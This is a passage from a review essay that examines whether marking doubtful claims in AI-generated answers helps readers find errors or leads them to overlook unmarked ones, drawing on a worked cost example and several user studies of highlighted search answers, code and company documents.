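A reader with time to check only 18 claims would find eight errors by checking the marked ones, but about one by choosing claims at random. Nearly half of the marked claims are false, compared with about 1% of the unmarked ones. If the detector caught 70% of errors and flagged 10% of true claims, which is closer to the best long-answer results of Obeso and colleagues, it would mark 26 claims and leave three errors unmarked.

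The two remaining errors are hard to find. A reader would have to check more than 50 unmarked claims at random for an even chance of finding at least one of them, and about 120 on average to find both. Few readers would do this after correcting eight errors, since the report would seem thoroughly checked.

The cost depends on which two errors the detector misses. Suppose nine of the ten errors would each cost the town $100, while the tenth, the price of the lead pipes, would cost $100,000. If the detector is equally likely to miss any of them, the unmarked errors cost about $20,000 on average. But in four reports out of five, the detector catches the pipe error and the unmarked errors cost only $200, while in the fifth they cost more than $100,000. The detector's catch rate doesn't show this difference, so the council should check the price of the pipes whether or not it is marked.

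The marks can also make a careful reader do worse. A specialist who would have found nine of the ten errors by reading everything closely will find only eight by checking just the marked claims. A hurried reader who would have found two will also find eight that way. Readers who check only the marked claims do worse only if they would have found more errors on their own than the detector marks.

This calculation assumes that readers check every marked claim and recognise each error. It also assumes that how hard an error is for people to see doesn't affect whether the detector misses it. If the detector misses the same subtle errors that readers do, even a reader who checks the unmarked text may not find them.

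### Coloured passages in search, code and company documents

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested highlights in search answers. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using a search tool that ran on GPT-3. Some participants saw plain answers. Others saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and some of them also saw the more probable numbers in green.

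On two easy comparisons, all three groups were about equally accurate. On the third, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26% of participants with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw a doubtful number and searched again. But of the 31 people with highlights who began by asking the tool for the whole third comparison, only 15 made a useful follow-up search.

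The experiment couldn't show whether people overlook unmarked errors. Spatharioti and colleagues set up the tool to give mostly correct numbers with high confidence and to make its mistakes with low confidence. A real model can also be wrong with high confidence, and the two-colour version would show such an error in green.

Token probabilities were much less useful in code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three faulty short programs written by OpenAI's Codex. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on code that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when they corrected the same program.

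| Highlights | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Tokens that earlier programmers had changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

The programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on earlier corrections than with highlights based on probability, which gave no benefit over plain code. Chance could explain the differences in tests passed. One programmer said of the probability highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". A function can have many good names, so each name has a low probability without being wrong. In the search experiment, the highlights covered only measurements, where a low probability was more likely to indicate a doubtful fact.

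In the same study, programmers who saw highlights based on earlier corrections left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in code without highlights. The unmarked parts needed fewer corrections, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that programmers neglected them. The published averages imply that without highlights, programmers would have left roughly 87% of the same tokens unchanged too. The highlights may therefore have had little effect on how much unmarked code people corrected.

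One of the programs, which converted numbers to base 7, had two errors. The highlights based on earlier corrections marked the first, an extra zero, and removing it made the program pass all the tests. No highlight marked the second, which made the program fail in one unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with correction-based highlights missed that case, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These groups are too small to show whether highlights made the error easier to miss. Among the programmers who missed it, those with correction-based highlights finished in 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those without highlights.

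In a newer experiment, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026, *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*) had GPT-5 write documents about fictional companies and answers based on them, some with planted errors. Twelve people used the answers to complete quizzes and could open the source documents. They got 78.1% of the questions right with unmarked answers, 84.4% when one colour marked every doubtful sentence, and 87.5% when separate colours marked sentences that contradicted the source and sentences that merely lacked support.

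Adding a written explanation to each mark didn't measurably help (86.9%), but participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. They also opened the source documents less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. The evidence for this difference is weak, though some participants said the explanations saved them effort. A reader who accepts an explanation instead of opening the source is relying on one model's text to check another's.

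The detector, also GPT-5, flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, so again almost no errors were left unmarked. In a further test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in half of the answers. Participants answered 78.6% of the questions correctly with reversed labels and 90.0% with the original labels. The two halves used different questions, so the reversed labels may not explain the whole difference. The result also doesn't separate the effect of missing marks from that of false ones.

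These experiments give fairly good evidence that people catch more errors when the marks are accurate. They don't show whether people then miss more of the unmarked errors, because two of the experiments had almost no unmarked errors by design and the third had only one. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same text, with some errors marked for one group and none for the other, and comparing how often each group finds the errors marked for neither.

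### How readers interpret unmarked text

Readers may still neglect the unmarked passages because, as *SpanUQ* (2026) points out, a user who sees highlights on part of an answer may reasonably infer that a system has checked the rest. This inference is most dangerous when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample, because a method that measures variation between samples then assigns the claim low uncertainty. *SpanUQ* recommends that interfaces make clear that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct statement.

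In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts that support an answer helped people check it faster but also made them more likely to accept it, which is harmful when the answer is wrong. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

More accurate marks may not be enough to solve these problems. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations with several kinds of highlights. Human-made highlights had only modestly different effects from automatic ones. Whether highlights helped depended more on the subject, the language and the editor's speed.

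User preferences are also an uncertain guide to design. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), users preferred a display that coloured every phrase by its reliability score. The researchers had written the scores by hand, so the study couldn't test how the display works when the scores are wrong. People in Kamei and colleagues' experiment preferred explanations, which is another reason to measure how many errors people find as well as which display they like.

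*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests detecting and highlighting these inconsistencies automatically. This would not help with the mistaken explanation of BVI noise, which was consistent.

In a long text, readers must also choose which of many marked passages to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a tool that groups uncertain content into items to inspect, ranks them by priority, and gives context and possible responses for each. They compared it with ordinary confidence cues in a study of 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking. With the tool, participants checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding. Because both versions marked doubtful content, the study can't show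 how many of the unmarked errors readers would have found in plain text.
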